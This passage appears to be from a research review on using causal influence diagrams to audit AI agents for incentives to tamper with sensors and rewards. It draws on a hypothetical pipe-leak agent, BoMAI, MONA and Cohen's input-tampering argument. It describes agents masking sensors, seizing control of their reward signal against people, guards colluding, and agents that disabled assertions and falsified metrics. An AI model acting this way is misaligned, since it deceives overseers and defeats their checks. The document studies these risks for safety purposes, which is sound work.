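*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (Chen and Lin, 2025) compares two substitutes for the natural indirect effect. The interventional version replaces the value the mediator would have had in this run with a random draw from its usual values. In the leak example, this would mean that a technician covers the sensor in a random 80% of the runs in which the agent repairs. The average utility would be 0.68, a gain of 0.08, whether or not frost was involved, even though the true gain in the first frost example is zero on every day.

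Chen and Lin report a result by Miles that this measure can be non-zero even when no individual has an effect running through the mediator. In the frost example, the sensor's condition doesn't affect the reading on mild days, and masking doesn't affect the sensor's condition on frosty days. One half of the path or the other is therefore inactive every day, but the measure can still be non-zero because it averages over both kinds of day. If the graph itself has no path, the same half is missing in every run, so the measure is zero.

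The separable version splits the treatment into two parts, one that acts only on the mediator and one that acts on the outcome in other ways. A technician would cover the sensor as the agent would have, while the agent repairs the pipe. In frost, the technician's mask would slip off too, and the average would correctly stay at 0.6. This works only if the technician's mask would slip off in exactly the runs where the agent's would, and if repairing the pipe doesn't affect whether the mask sticks. Experiments can check these conditions on average but not for each run. Chen and Lin prove that if the conditions hold only on average, the measure may again be non-zero when no effect runs through the mediator.

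An auditor who mainly wants to know whether an AI system gains from tampering can avoid the problem by comparing the best plan that tampers with the best plan that doesn't, as in the last column of the table. This comparison needs only the expected utility of each plan, which experiments can measure, but it covers only the tampering plans that someone has thought of.

An auditor can also measure how an agent's behaviour responds to incentives. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, calls the analysis of causal influence diagrams descriptive, because it identifies the incentives a system already has. Su proposes installing incentives in personal AI agents and measuring their "incentive elasticity", which is zero if the agent's decisions don't take the incentive into account. In 240 runs with two language models, encouraging words in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy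 that gave the agents more resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Extra resources would probably help an agent whatever it was pursuing, so this result doesn't show how strongly the agents respond to reward. For the leak agent, an auditor could vary the penalty for masking and record how often the agent masks.

### What screening is good for

The path test can be defended as a design tool because it takes little effort at that stage. A flagged sensor shows designers a particular route to close, and a false alarm leads to some extra thought or a minor design change. But a certifier that rejected every finished system with a flagged sensor would reject nearly all of them.

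Ruling out even one route also leaves less for the remaining evidence to establish. Suppose an agent gains nothing by damaging a sensor, and the only worry is that one in a hundred of its repairs damages the sensor by accident. If its repairs in testing resemble its repairs in use, 300 test repairs have a 95% chance of including at least one case of damage. If the agent gains from the damage, the same tests are much weaker evidence, because it might behave well in testing and tamper later. Ordinary testing can therefore be stronger evidence when the agent has no incentive to tamper, provided that training has produced an agent that pursues the objective in the diagram.

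*MONA* makes a similar trade. It defines a multi-step reward hack as an undesired strategy in which the high return requires at least two steps and none of them is enough alone. Such a hack can still happen under MONA, but the training no longer rewards the agent for setting one up, so the overseer can concentrate on single actions that look better than they are. An agent that takes 50 steps with 20 options at each has 1,000 possible single actions but 490,000 pairs of actions at different steps. The agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer, and *MONA* recommends combining the method with others that address this.

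### Audits and practice by 2026

The clearest proposal to use incentive analysis in audits is in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, which the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in November 2023. "Causal" in the title refers to the chain of causes behind an AI system's effects on the world, from governance and training to behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues propose audits of a system's behaviour, security, deployment, training design and governance. Under training design, they recommend a risk assessment before training begins, which "may employ approaches such as incentive analysis". They don't mention the method anywhere else in the long framework. Regulators, auditors and developers would each assess the risks of training a highly capable system, and a publicly accountable institution would decide whether to go ahead,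 with incentive analysis as one optional input.

Sharkey and colleagues also point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has a capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. The path test, by contrast, can show that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. Sharkey and colleagues want auditors to review any change in what a system can access, such as a new software tool. That would be a good time to repeat the path test, because a new tool can add arrows from the agent's decisions.

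Practical use had not gone much further by late 2026. In 2024 Carey found only a limited number of attempts to turn the theory into practical specifications, including Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender and Ward and colleagues' adaptation of the control incentive to the behaviour of language models. In 2025 *MONA*, from Google DeepMind, applied the theory to a training method. Much of the other recent use is theoretical. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for instance, uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. No published audit or regulation appears to require an incentive diagram.

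## Whether the graph matches the world

An auditor who asked for an incentive diagram would have to decide whether to believe it. Supporters and critics of certification first disagree on this point, because the path theorem assumes the graph is correct. If the diagram leaves out a causal influence that exists in the world, the proof is still valid but its conclusion may be false.

In the design with the flow meter, the reward program reads only the meter in the locked cabinet, and the supervisor watches the original sensor. In the graph, every path from the agent to the meter's reading goes through the pipe. Now suppose both instruments send their signals through one cable that runs outside the cabinet and is missing from the graph. The agent masks the sensor by clipping on a device that holds the cable's signal at "safe". If the flow meter itself always works, the agent's expected utilities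 are as follows.

| Action | According to the diagram | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mask | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent masks the sensor, both instruments read "safe", and the pipe leaks. The certificate depended on the claim that the agent could affect the flow meter only through the water, but the agent can also affect it through the cable. If an engineer adds the cable as a node L, with arrows from the decision to L and from L to both readings, the test flags L. The test still clears the supervisor's reading because no reward depends on it, even though the agent falsifies that reading as a by-product of falsifying the other one.

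*Who Verifies the Graph?* (Rovai, 2026) measures how a wrong graph affects a different kind of certificate. Rovai's earlier design lets an AI agent act only when a stored causal graph and past data together imply that the action will help. With the correct graph, the design approved no harmful actions. After Rovai removed one hidden common cause from the graph, the design approved harmful actions in 15% of all cases, and each approval carried a certificate with no internal error. When the hidden cause had only a weak influence, leaving it out did no damage, but nothing in the certificate showed whether the omission was harmful.

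### Different diagrams, identical data

An engineer could discover the shared cable by masking the sensor once during a leak and checking the flow meter. Other omissions would not show up in any number of such trials. One example is the leak diagram that had an arrow to the reading from the decision instead of from the sensor. Carey gives two models that such trials could not distinguish. In both, the decision D is 0 or 1 and a variable W copies it. In the first, U = W + D, so the diagram has an arrow from W to U. In the second, U = 2D, so it has no such arrow.

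| | U in the first model | U in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D = 1, but someone sets W to 0 | 1 | 2 |

W always equals D, so every policy produces the same data in both models, and they differ only in the last row. Only the first model has an instrumental control incentive on W. If W were a sensor, we could never tell from records of the agent's behaviour whether the agent gained through the sensor or the sensor merely changed whenever the agent did something to its own benefit.

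The models in Carey's other pair differ in the direction of an arrow between two variables that the agent doesn't affect. In one model, Y is 0 or 1 at random and W copies it. In the other, W is random and Y copies it. In both, U = W + D. If each value is equally likely, the agent can expect at most 1.5. Being able to set Y would raise that maximum to 2 in the first model and leave it unchanged in the second. Sometimes the order of events shows which way the arrow points, since a log entry can't cause the event it records, but it may not help with two sensors that always agree.

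*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) sorts causal questions into three layers, by whether answering them requires seeing, doing or imagining. Watching the agent work answers questions in the first layer, and trying each of its actions answers some in the second. Carey's pairs also differ in the second layer, but only intervening on W or Y reveals the difference. Data on the agent's behaviour alone can therefore refute the claim that its actions leave a measurement unchanged, but can't establish which route an effect takes to the reward.

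### How finely to divide the variables

An engineer could also have shown the shared cable's effect without drawing the cable, by adding arrows from the decision directly to the two readings. That diagram is correct, but the path test reports the pipe's state and the flow meter's reading, as it did for the wrong diagram. The difference shows up only in the follow-up check, which deletes the pipe and searches forwards from the decision again. With the added arrows, the search reaches the flow meter's reading, which shows that the agent can affect that reading without acting through the pipe.

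Merging variables is safer than leaving them out, because it can cause false alarms but doesn't hide paths. If the engineer drew the pipe and the original sensor as a single node, "state of the pump room", every path in the finer diagram would still exist in the coarser one, as long as merging created no loop. The test would flag the merged node because the pipe affects the reward, and the engineer could no longer see that the sensor alone would not be flagged.

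*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives some rules for choosing variables. It must be clear how to measure each variable and how to set it, and no value of one variable may rule out a value of another. Defining C as "the sensor and its cable work" would break the last rule, because C couldn't be 1 while L is 0. An instruction to set C to 1 and leave the cable masked would then make no sense, so the engineer has to define C as the condition of the sensor alone.

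### Which part of the system makes the decision

The test's result also depends on which part of the system the analyst treats as the agent, as Carey's Q-learner showed. In the original leak example, a Q-learner would learn to mask the sensor every time. But if the analyst draws only the step that picks the action with the highest estimated reward, the test finds no incentive to control the sensor.

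Christiano raised a similar objection in 2019, as Kenton and colleagues report. An actor-critic system has a critic, which predicts the reward of each action, and an actor, which chooses actions based on those predictions. The critic's objective is to predict rewards accurately. An analyst might reasonably draw a diagram in which only the critic is an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the world nor the reward lies on a path from the decision to the utility, so the test finds no incentive to control either, even though in practice the system is trying to influence both. Kenton and colleagues draw the actor and the critic as two agents with different utilities, and the single-agent test doesn't apply to that diagram. If the analyst instead draws the whole system as one agent choosing actions to get reward, the test finds an incentive to control both the state and the reward.

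Kenton and colleagues explain these errors by giving each variable a companion node, its mechanism, which represents how the variable responds to its causes. The sensor's mechanism, for example, determines whether masking works. If masks stopped working, further training would lower the Q-learner's estimate for masking from 0.9 to −0.1, and the program would start repairing the pipe. The estimate's mechanism therefore depends on the sensor's mechanism, which an ordinary influence diagram doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an analyst can trust the path test only when no variables other than decisions have mechanisms that depend on other mechanisms.

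This condition casts doubt on a published example. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks, so that no path would run through the user's later opinions. But designers usually fit such a model to past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they see, the fitted model would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to how its posts shape opinions, which Kenton and colleagues interpret as goal-directed influence. The same diagram would be sound if the designers derived the predictions in a way that left this influence out.

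### Graphs that change over time

Carey notes that a fixed graph can't describe some situations. Suppose the flow meter sends its signal by radio while its battery is charged and switches to the shared cable when the battery runs low. On most days the agent can't reach the meter, but it can when the meter uses the cable. The engineer can draw every arrow that might ever exist, but this causes more false alarms.

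A single causal influence diagram can't include all the possible arrows if they form a loop. If the sensor switches on the flow meter on some days and the flow meter switches on the sensor on others, the engineer needs separate nodes for each day or a tree that branches by case. Carey suggests developing graphical tests for such trees.

Maintenance can also change the graph. If a technician reroutes the flow meter's signal through the sensor's cable to save money, the certificate is no longer valid, even if the agent, the reward program and both instruments stay the same.

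### Evaluators who adapt

A human evaluator may respond to the agent's whole policy rather than to a particular action. Suppose the supervisor sets a bonus before each shift equal to the share of earlier shifts on which the original sensor read "safe". The agent's utility for the shift is the bonus minus the cost of its action. In a diagram of one shift, the bonus comes before the decision, so the agent's action can't affect it. The test therefore finds that the agent gains nothing from controlling the pipe, the sensor or the reading, and the agent's best action is to do nothing.

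The result is different if training compares policies over many shifts. Always masking earns a bonus of 1 and averages 0.9 per shift, always repairing averages 0.6, and doing nothing averages 0. These are the same values as in the original leak, where the agent masks the sensor.

A diagram that covered several shifts and counted the later bonuses would have an arrow from each reading to the next bonus, and the test would flag the sensor. But even that diagram would miss a supervisor who set the bonus after reading the agent's code or running it in a simulator. The agent's policy would then affect the bonus, although none of its real actions would. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar small game, in which one agent's action affects only a second agent's utility, and the second agent's action affects the first agent's utility. There is no path from the first agent's decision to its own utility,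 but its policy affects that utility because the second agent responds to the policy. Their method fails to recognise the first agent as an agent, and they leave open which agents would learn to use this kind of influence.

The supervisor could remove the route by fixing the bonus rule and its inputs before learning anything about the agent, but could not then respond to what the agent turned out to be like.

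### Testing arrows by experiment

The most direct way to test whether the graph is right to omit an arrow from one variable to another is to set the first to different values, hold all other variables fixed, and see whether the second responds. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out discovery, and it recovers the correct graph if the experimenter can set every variable and knows the resulting probabilities exactly.

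To test the arrow from the original sensor's condition C to the flow meter's reading R, an engineer would hold the agent's action, the pipe, the original reading and the flow meter's condition fixed at each combination of values. Three actions and three two-valued variables give 24 combinations, and trying each with the sensor intact and with it covered makes 48 cases. At 300 runs per case, testing this one arrow takes 14,400 runs. Quicker methods exist, but Kenton and colleagues note that they usually need further assumptions.

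A finite number of runs can't show that an effect is zero. If the flow meter reports a leak correctly in 300 runs with the sensor covered, the engineer can be 95% confident that covering the sensor disturbs the meter less than 1% of the time. Suppose the true figure is 1%. An agent that repairs the pipe then expects 0.6, and it would expect 0.601 if the sensor alone were covered. The agent therefore has a tiny incentive to control the sensor, and would cover it only if it could do so during the repair for a penalty below 0.001. An experiment can show that tampering isn't worthwhile under the present penalties, but the path theorem's conclusion that it wouldn't be worthwhile under any penalties no longer applies.

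Rovai used randomised trials to check the approvals that followed from the wrong graph, comparing each action's measured effect with the estimate in the certificate before the action went ahead. The comparison caught every harmful approval, and when the graph was correct it raised 2 false alarms in 555 checks. Observational data could not have revealed the missing cause. But safe trials were available for only about 70% of the actions, and refusing the rest meant giving up some useful ones.

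### Finding the decision by experiment

Kenton and colleagues also propose experiments that identify the agent itself. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips on ice in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time. If experimenters instead put the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, it will go left. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change its behaviour if someone widened the pipe.

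The procedure has three steps.

1. Run leave-one-out discovery on all the variables and their mechanisms together.
2. For each mechanism that responds to another variable's mechanism, check whether it still responds after the experimenters cut that other variable off from its effects. If it does, the system values the other variable for its own sake. Also check that the response disappears when the experimenters cut the responding variable off from its own effects.
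3. Wherever both checks succeed, label the responding variable a decision and the other a utility.

In the leak example, training responds to changes in how the sensor works, but the response disappears if the experimenters stop the reading from affecting the reward. The sensor is therefore a means to the objective and not part of it. The procedure would reveal that the Q-learner's choices depend on how the sensor works, which the misleading diagram did not show.

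Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents respond optimally to every change the experimenters make, and that the experimenters can make each variable respond to its causes in any way they like. The assumptions also exclude two agents that share one utility, because the procedure would merge them. A human evaluator who shared the agent's objective would therefore appear in the diagram as part of the agent.

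The experiments would also be expensive for a large AI system, because the experimenters would have to retrain it after each change. Most trained policies don't adapt once training ends, so Kenton and colleagues treat the training process as part of the agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can't be applied in practice. It adds that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism, so one can write the same causal model with or without mechanisms and get different answers. Carey agrees that the results still depend on this choice.

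### Diagrams that software builds

Software can build diagrams too large for a person to draw. *AgentLens* (2026) draws a graph of an AI agent's components, with arrows where one component calls another, passes it data or controls what it does. It then looks for paths from outside inputs to security-critical operations. An engineer could run a similar search from the agent's decisions to the reward program. A graph built from an agent's software would include a log file that two components share, but not a physical cable that they share.

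*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model to build graphs from the records of AI agents working together, to help people find which step caused a failure. One version draws an arrow only where a step builds on an earlier one, because unsupported causal links could mislead the reader. That rule is sensible for explaining failures, but if an auditor ran the path test on such a graph, a missing arrow would mean only that the records contained no evidence of an influence. A safety check needs to include any arrow that is in doubt.

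In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) proposes an algorithm for constructing influence diagrams automatically. It uses a causal graph of the variables to work out which parts of a utility function can be separated. Because it takes that graph as given, it can't provide evidence for or against an arrow. The algorithm also requires the graph to include every effect that any two variables share. In Vassend's example, someone judges orange juice and a medicine separately until they learn that the two interact to cause a nasty side effect. Vassend calls the requirement a tentative modelling assumption that depends on empirical facts.

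### Proof for software, walls for hardware

For software, an engineer can sometimes prove that an arrow is absent. One part of a program does not interfere with another if no change to the first part's data can alter what the second part produces. If a verifier proves this for the original sensor's files and the reward calculation, the arrows from the sensor to the utility are absent. The proof covers every input, so it supports the path theorem in a way that testing can't. But it applies to a mathematical description of the machine, so it doesn't cover a faulty memory chip or an administrator who replaces the program.

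Physical isolation can do the same for the rest of the world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes the most detailed design of this kind, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can only print text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The computer has a formally verified operating system and no connection to the outside. When the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. The agent considers only the current episode's rewards when it chooses its actions.

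The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves, when the episode's rewards are already final. The diagram therefore has no path from the agent's actions through the outside world to those rewards, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent has no incentive to control anything outside. The design resembles MONA in ignoring later rewards, but here walls and a door physically prevent most of the influences that the diagram leaves out.

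The isolation doesn't protect the operator, the keyboard or the reward, which are all inside the room and on the path to the agent's utility. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. The operator may also carry an answer out of the room, so the agent can still change outside measurements as a side effect. The leak agent couldn't be confined to a room like BoMAI's because it has to reach the pipe.

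Cohen and colleagues also note that the diagram could fail because the computer stores the rewards in memory, which can change. An advanced agent might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the stored rewards. The risk depends on the agent's model of the world, which could treat its reward either as what the operator gave or as what the computer has stored. If nobody has tampered with the memory, all past data fit both versions equally well, as with Carey's two models.

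Their remedy is to make the agent favour models that need little memory during an episode, because tracking the outside world takes extra memory. They prove that with a severe enough memory penalty, the agent will probably come to use only models without the dangerous route, assuming that any accurate model with that route needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, they report that good game-playing agents used more memory in larger game environments. An earlier version of the work, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. They warn that a diagram with good properties does not guarantee that the agent will behave well.

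### Which absent arrows can be proved

The certificate for the flow meter design depends on ten absent arrows, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

| Absent arrows | Best available evidence | What the certifier still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| C → U, O → U | Proof from the reward program's code | The hardware runs the code as written, and nobody replaces it. |
| C → K, O → K, C → R, O → R | Experiments on the original sensor | Any remaining effect is too small to matter, and nobody rewires the instruments later. |
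| S → K | Flooding the room and checking the flow meter | Real floods are no worse than the test floods. |
| C → S | Covering the sensor and watching the pipe | As for the other experiments on the sensor. |
| D → K, D → R | Proof for software permissions, and trials of each known physical action | The agent has no action that nobody tried. |

Timing can rule out some arrows more easily. A reading taken before the agent acts can't depend on the action, as long as nobody can rewrite the record afterwards.

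The last row of the table is the hardest to support. To test whether the agent can reach the flow meter by some route other than the pipe, an engineer can hold the pipe in its leaking state, try an action, and watch the meter. This catches any route the action uses, including a cable missing from the graph, but it doesn't test actions that nobody thought of. BoMAI's designers can at least describe all the agent's actions, because each one is a piece of text of limited length. If the limit were 100 characters, chosen from 26 letters and a space, there would be about 10^143 possible messages. The engineer couldn't try them all, and would have to rely on the walls as evidence that no message affected anything except through the operator.

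## Whether a trained system follows the incentives in the diagram

If an engineer has verified that every arrow missing from the diagram is rightly missing, the path theorem shows that an agent pursuing the diagram's utility gains nothing by controlling a cleared sensor. A certifier also wants to conclude that the system won't tamper with the sensor on purpose. That follows only if training has produced a system that pursues this utility and has an accurate picture of its surroundings.

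In the design with the flow meter, suppose the meter always works. The path test shows no incentive to control the supervisor's original sensor, but training might still produce any of these systems.

| Trained system | Expects from repairing | Expects from masking | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the flow meter's reading | 0.6 | −0.1 | repairs |
| Pursues the flow meter's reading, but wrongly models the meter as copying the original sensor | 0.6 | 0.9 | masks |
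| Pursues the original sensor's reading | 0.6 | 0.9 | masks |
| Pursues the flow meter's reading, but acts at random one time in twenty | 0.6 | −0.1 | usually repairs, but masks in one run out of sixty |

The same certificate covers all four systems. Ordinary testing would soon expose the one that acts at random, since it would almost certainly mask the sensor at least once in 300 runs. The system with the wrong model and the one with the wrong goal are harder to catch, because both would repair the pipe in every test where they knew the sensor couldn't be covered.

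### A reward and the signal that carries it

Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, argues that a sufficiently advanced agent trained on reward would interfere with its reward signal even if the reward were perfect. He made the argument in a 2022 paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, and explains it in an interview on the Hear This Idea podcast, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

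In one thought experiment, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience what produces the reward and, as with the rewards in BoMAI's memory, at least two explanations fit everything it has seen. The reward could be the number on the box (the "distal" model) or the number the camera sees (the "proximal" model).

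The agent can find out which model is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent then gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and preventing anyone from ever taking that control away. Cohen expects a capable enough agent to put all the energy it can get into this, including energy that people need to grow food.

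If an engineer drew the camera as a node, it would lie on a path from the decision to the reward, so the path test identifies the same risk. Cohen's argument adds a reason to expect an agent to discover this path even if no tampering occurred during its training.

The leak example shows how little suspicion the agent needs. Suppose it works n shifts, each starting with a leaking pipe and an uncovered sensor, and doesn't know whether its reward depends on the pipe or on the reading. Let p be the probability it gives to the reading. Masking once settles the question. If the reward depends on the pipe, the agent loses 0.7 on that shift. If it depends on the reading, the agent gains 0.3 on that shift and every later one. Trying the mask is therefore worthwhile when

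$$p > \frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.3n}$$

For a single shift, p has to exceed 0.7. For ten shifts it has to exceed about 0.19, and for a thousand about 0.002.

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions, most of which can fail.

| Assumption | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would. | Narrow tasks, where a fixed routine does well without such reasoning |
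| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | Agents designed to plan differently, one of which Cohen has built in theory |
| It doesn't start out finding the distal model far more plausible. | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than a model that includes the computer scoring the game |
| Experiments cost it little. | An agent that counts only its next few rewards |
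| Its range of actions is rich enough for some plan to secure control of the reward. | An agent with few possible actions |
| It can usually beat less capable opponents in a game that it is possible to win. | An agent no more capable than the people overseeing it |

Training for short horizons, as in *MONA*, makes the fourth assumption less likely to hold. Covering the camera a few times in training and pressing a button that marks those rewards as false may not break the third. The proximal model would then need only a small change, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. Cohen thinks repeated interventions like this might eventually make the proximal model so complicated that the agent ignores it, and would like people to study the idea.

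Cohen thinks that using other advanced agents to guard an advanced agent doesn't help, because the guards have reward signals of their own. The most capable agent could offer to secure the maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

Cohen says the uncertainty about the outcome lies in whether the argument's assumptions hold, and considers the outcome likely in practice. Cohen also doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, because an agent that visibly tampers and can't resist being switched off has chosen a poor plan for long-term reward. Weaker agents have nevertheless disabled assertions and falsified metrics. An agent doesn't need a long-term plan if tampering increases its reward within the task.

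### Whether training produces an agent that pursues reward

Cohen's argument is about an agent that selects its actions to maximise reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* objects that training on reward doesn't automatically produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would be a reward optimiser if it reliably chose to collect the reward and leave the pizza. In the training that Turner analyses, the training program uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the network does not seek reward.

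An incentive in the diagram may have no effect on what the agent learns. Suppose an untrained leak agent masks the sensor once in a million runs, and its training lasts 100,000 runs. The agent then has about a 90% chance of never masking the sensor in training. If it never does, training can't strengthen masking, even though masking has the highest payoff in the diagram.

The essay covers only model-free policy-gradient training, in which the program adjusts the policy directly and doesn't predict the consequences of actions. A program that searches possible plans and scores each by its predicted reward could choose masking without having tried it.

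Cohen replies in the interview that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes. An agent that moves from one unfamiliar video game to the next must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of its goal. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not we call it reward. Cohen also finds it implausible that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. For narrow systems, Cohen thinks the two sides are describing the same thing, since saying that a chess program believes reward comes from winning is equivalent to saying that it just wants to win.

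They still disagree about how often training will produce a strong enough bias towards the intended goal. If Turner is right that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal, the utility node in the diagram may not represent what the agent pursues. The diagram is then weaker evidence both that the agent will tamper with a flagged sensor and that it will leave a cleared one alone.

### An evaluator that was right throughout training

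*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026) proves that even perfect feedback may not determine which goal an agent learns. It concerns training an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't check. In one example, a model labels code as correct or incorrect. The diagram has a node Y for whether the code is correct, a decision D for the model's answer, and a node E for the verdict of an evaluator, such as a human engineer. Arrows run from D and E to the utility, which is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise.

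An honest answer is the one the agent itself considers most likely to be true. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer the evaluator would consider most likely. The theorems concern robustly capable agents, which choose an optimal policy in every situation under consideration.

The first theorem covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess at the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess at the truth. Suppose the engineer overlooks a certain kind of bug 80% of the time, and the model always recognises it. The average reward is then 0.8 for answering "correct" and 0.2 for answering "incorrect". Every robustly capable agent will answer "correct", so training on this feedback can't produce an agent that is both capable and honest. If the engineer overlooked the bug only 20% of the time, the honest answer would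 get more reward.

The second theorem covers an evaluator who never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some other situation. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may still produce an evaluation simulator.

1. One goal rewards giving the true answer, and the other rewards matching the verdict.
2. In training every verdict is true, so the two goals have the same optimal policies.
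3. An agent that pursues the verdict is therefore optimal throughout training, and a method that is indifferent between optimal agents may produce it.
4. In the situation where the evaluator errs, this agent gives the false answer that matches the verdict.

The theorem rests on a lemma that applies to any objective, so the lemma also applies to the pipe. Suppose an engineer trains the agent in a simulator where nothing can cover the original sensor, and rewards it for the flow meter's reading. The two instruments always agree in the simulator, so an agent that pursued the original sensor's reading would also repair the pipe every time. In a real building where the sensor can be covered, that agent would cover it. This would happen even though the reward was accurate during training and the path test correctly cleared the original sensor for the objective the engineer specified.

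Economists have designed mechanisms that give people an incentive to be honest, such as sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. These mechanisms take the bidder's goals as given, and the winner receives the prize. But training has to shape the system's goals, and a deployed language model typically gets no reward for its answer, honest or not.

The impossibility result shows that training could produce a dishonest agent, but not how likely this is, and training might favour one goal over another that fits the feedback equally well. It also covers only methods that judge an agent by its behaviour. The paper suggests that feedback based on the network's internal workings might do better, but offers no solution.

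An engineer can rule out some wrong goals by training the agent in situations where those goals and the intended one lead to different actions. If the simulated sensor could be covered, an agent that pursued the sensor's reading would cover it and get −0.1 from the flow meter, and training would correct this behaviour. This wouldn't rule out a goal that led to different behaviour only when the agent discovered a shared cable missing from the simulator.

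### What a capable agent must know

A system can also tamper because its model of the world differs from the engineer's. Richens and Everitt's 2024 theorem limits how inaccurate a capable agent's model can be. The version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* applies to an agent that gives up at most δ in expected utility, compared with an optimal policy, under any of a wide range of changes to its environment. Each conditional probability in the agent's model then differs from the true one by at most an amount proportional to δ. The paper uses this to bound the error for a single variable. The errors add up over everything that influences the variable, so the bound is looser in larger diagrams, but it still shrinks to zero with δ.

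The theorem requires that no single policy be optimal under every change, because an agent with such a policy would not need to know what had changed. It also requires an "unmediated" task, in which the decision does not affect any variable that in turn affects the utility. Such a variable would lie on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so the theorem applies only where the path test flags nothing. The theorem covers a system that answers questions about the weather, but not an agent that can repair a pipe or mask a sensor.

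*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* cites Richens and Everitt's theorem, and a 2025 paper by Richens, Abel and colleagues, for the view that robustly capable agents represent the world internally, explicitly or not. It also reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) partly extend the theorem to mediated tasks.

An agent that acts on its surroundings may not need to know everything about them to perform perfectly. If the penalty for masking were 5, masking would always be worse than doing nothing, so an optimal agent would never mask the sensor and wouldn't need to know whether masks work.

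### Reading an agent's model from its choices

If engineers could extract the agent's model, they could compare it with their own diagram. Suppose the extracted model had an arrow from the agent's decision to the cable that both instruments share, and the engineers' diagram did not. One of the two would be wrong, and the engineers could find out which by experimenting on the cable.

An agent's choices reveal some of its beliefs. Suppose the leak agent pursues the original sensor's reading, and an engineer raises the penalty c for masking until the agent switches to repairing. Repairing is worth 0.6, and masking is worth m − c, where m is the agent's estimate of the probability that the mask works. If the agent switches at a penalty of 0.2, it must believe the mask has an 80% chance of working.

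But this calculation assumes that a reading of "safe" is worth exactly 1 to the agent. If it is worth v, the agent switches when

$$vm - c = 0.9v - 0.3$$

If the agent switches at 0.2, then v(0.9 − m) = 0.1. Agents with v = 0.5 and m = 0.7, v = 1 and m = 0.8, or v = 2 and m = 0.85 all switch at the same point. The engineer could find v separately by raising the cost of repairs until the agent stopped repairing, but only if the agent's goal has this form.

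Richens and Everitt's theorem also takes the agent's utility as given. In 2025 Bellot, Richens and Everitt relaxed this assumption to derive bounds on what an agent will do in new situations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that they consider only substitute goals that stay statistically correlated with the intended utility when the situation changes. This excludes the original sensor's reading, which agrees with the flow meter only while the sensor is intact.

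Researchers can look inside the network instead of inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices, but they then have to decode those beliefs. This is also the main obstacle to rewarding an agent for its beliefs. The impossibility paper assumes that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and says that the meaning of honesty is unclear without this assumption.

### Incentives that training hides

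Whether an incentive affects behaviour also depends on how training assigns credit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommender that developers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can become more accurate by learning what its users like, or by changing the users so that their clicks are easier to predict. When an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives, the paper calls this auto-induced distributional shift. An incentive is "hidden" if the learner behaves as if it weren't there. The paper warns that changing the learning algorithm or the training regime can reveal a hidden incentive.

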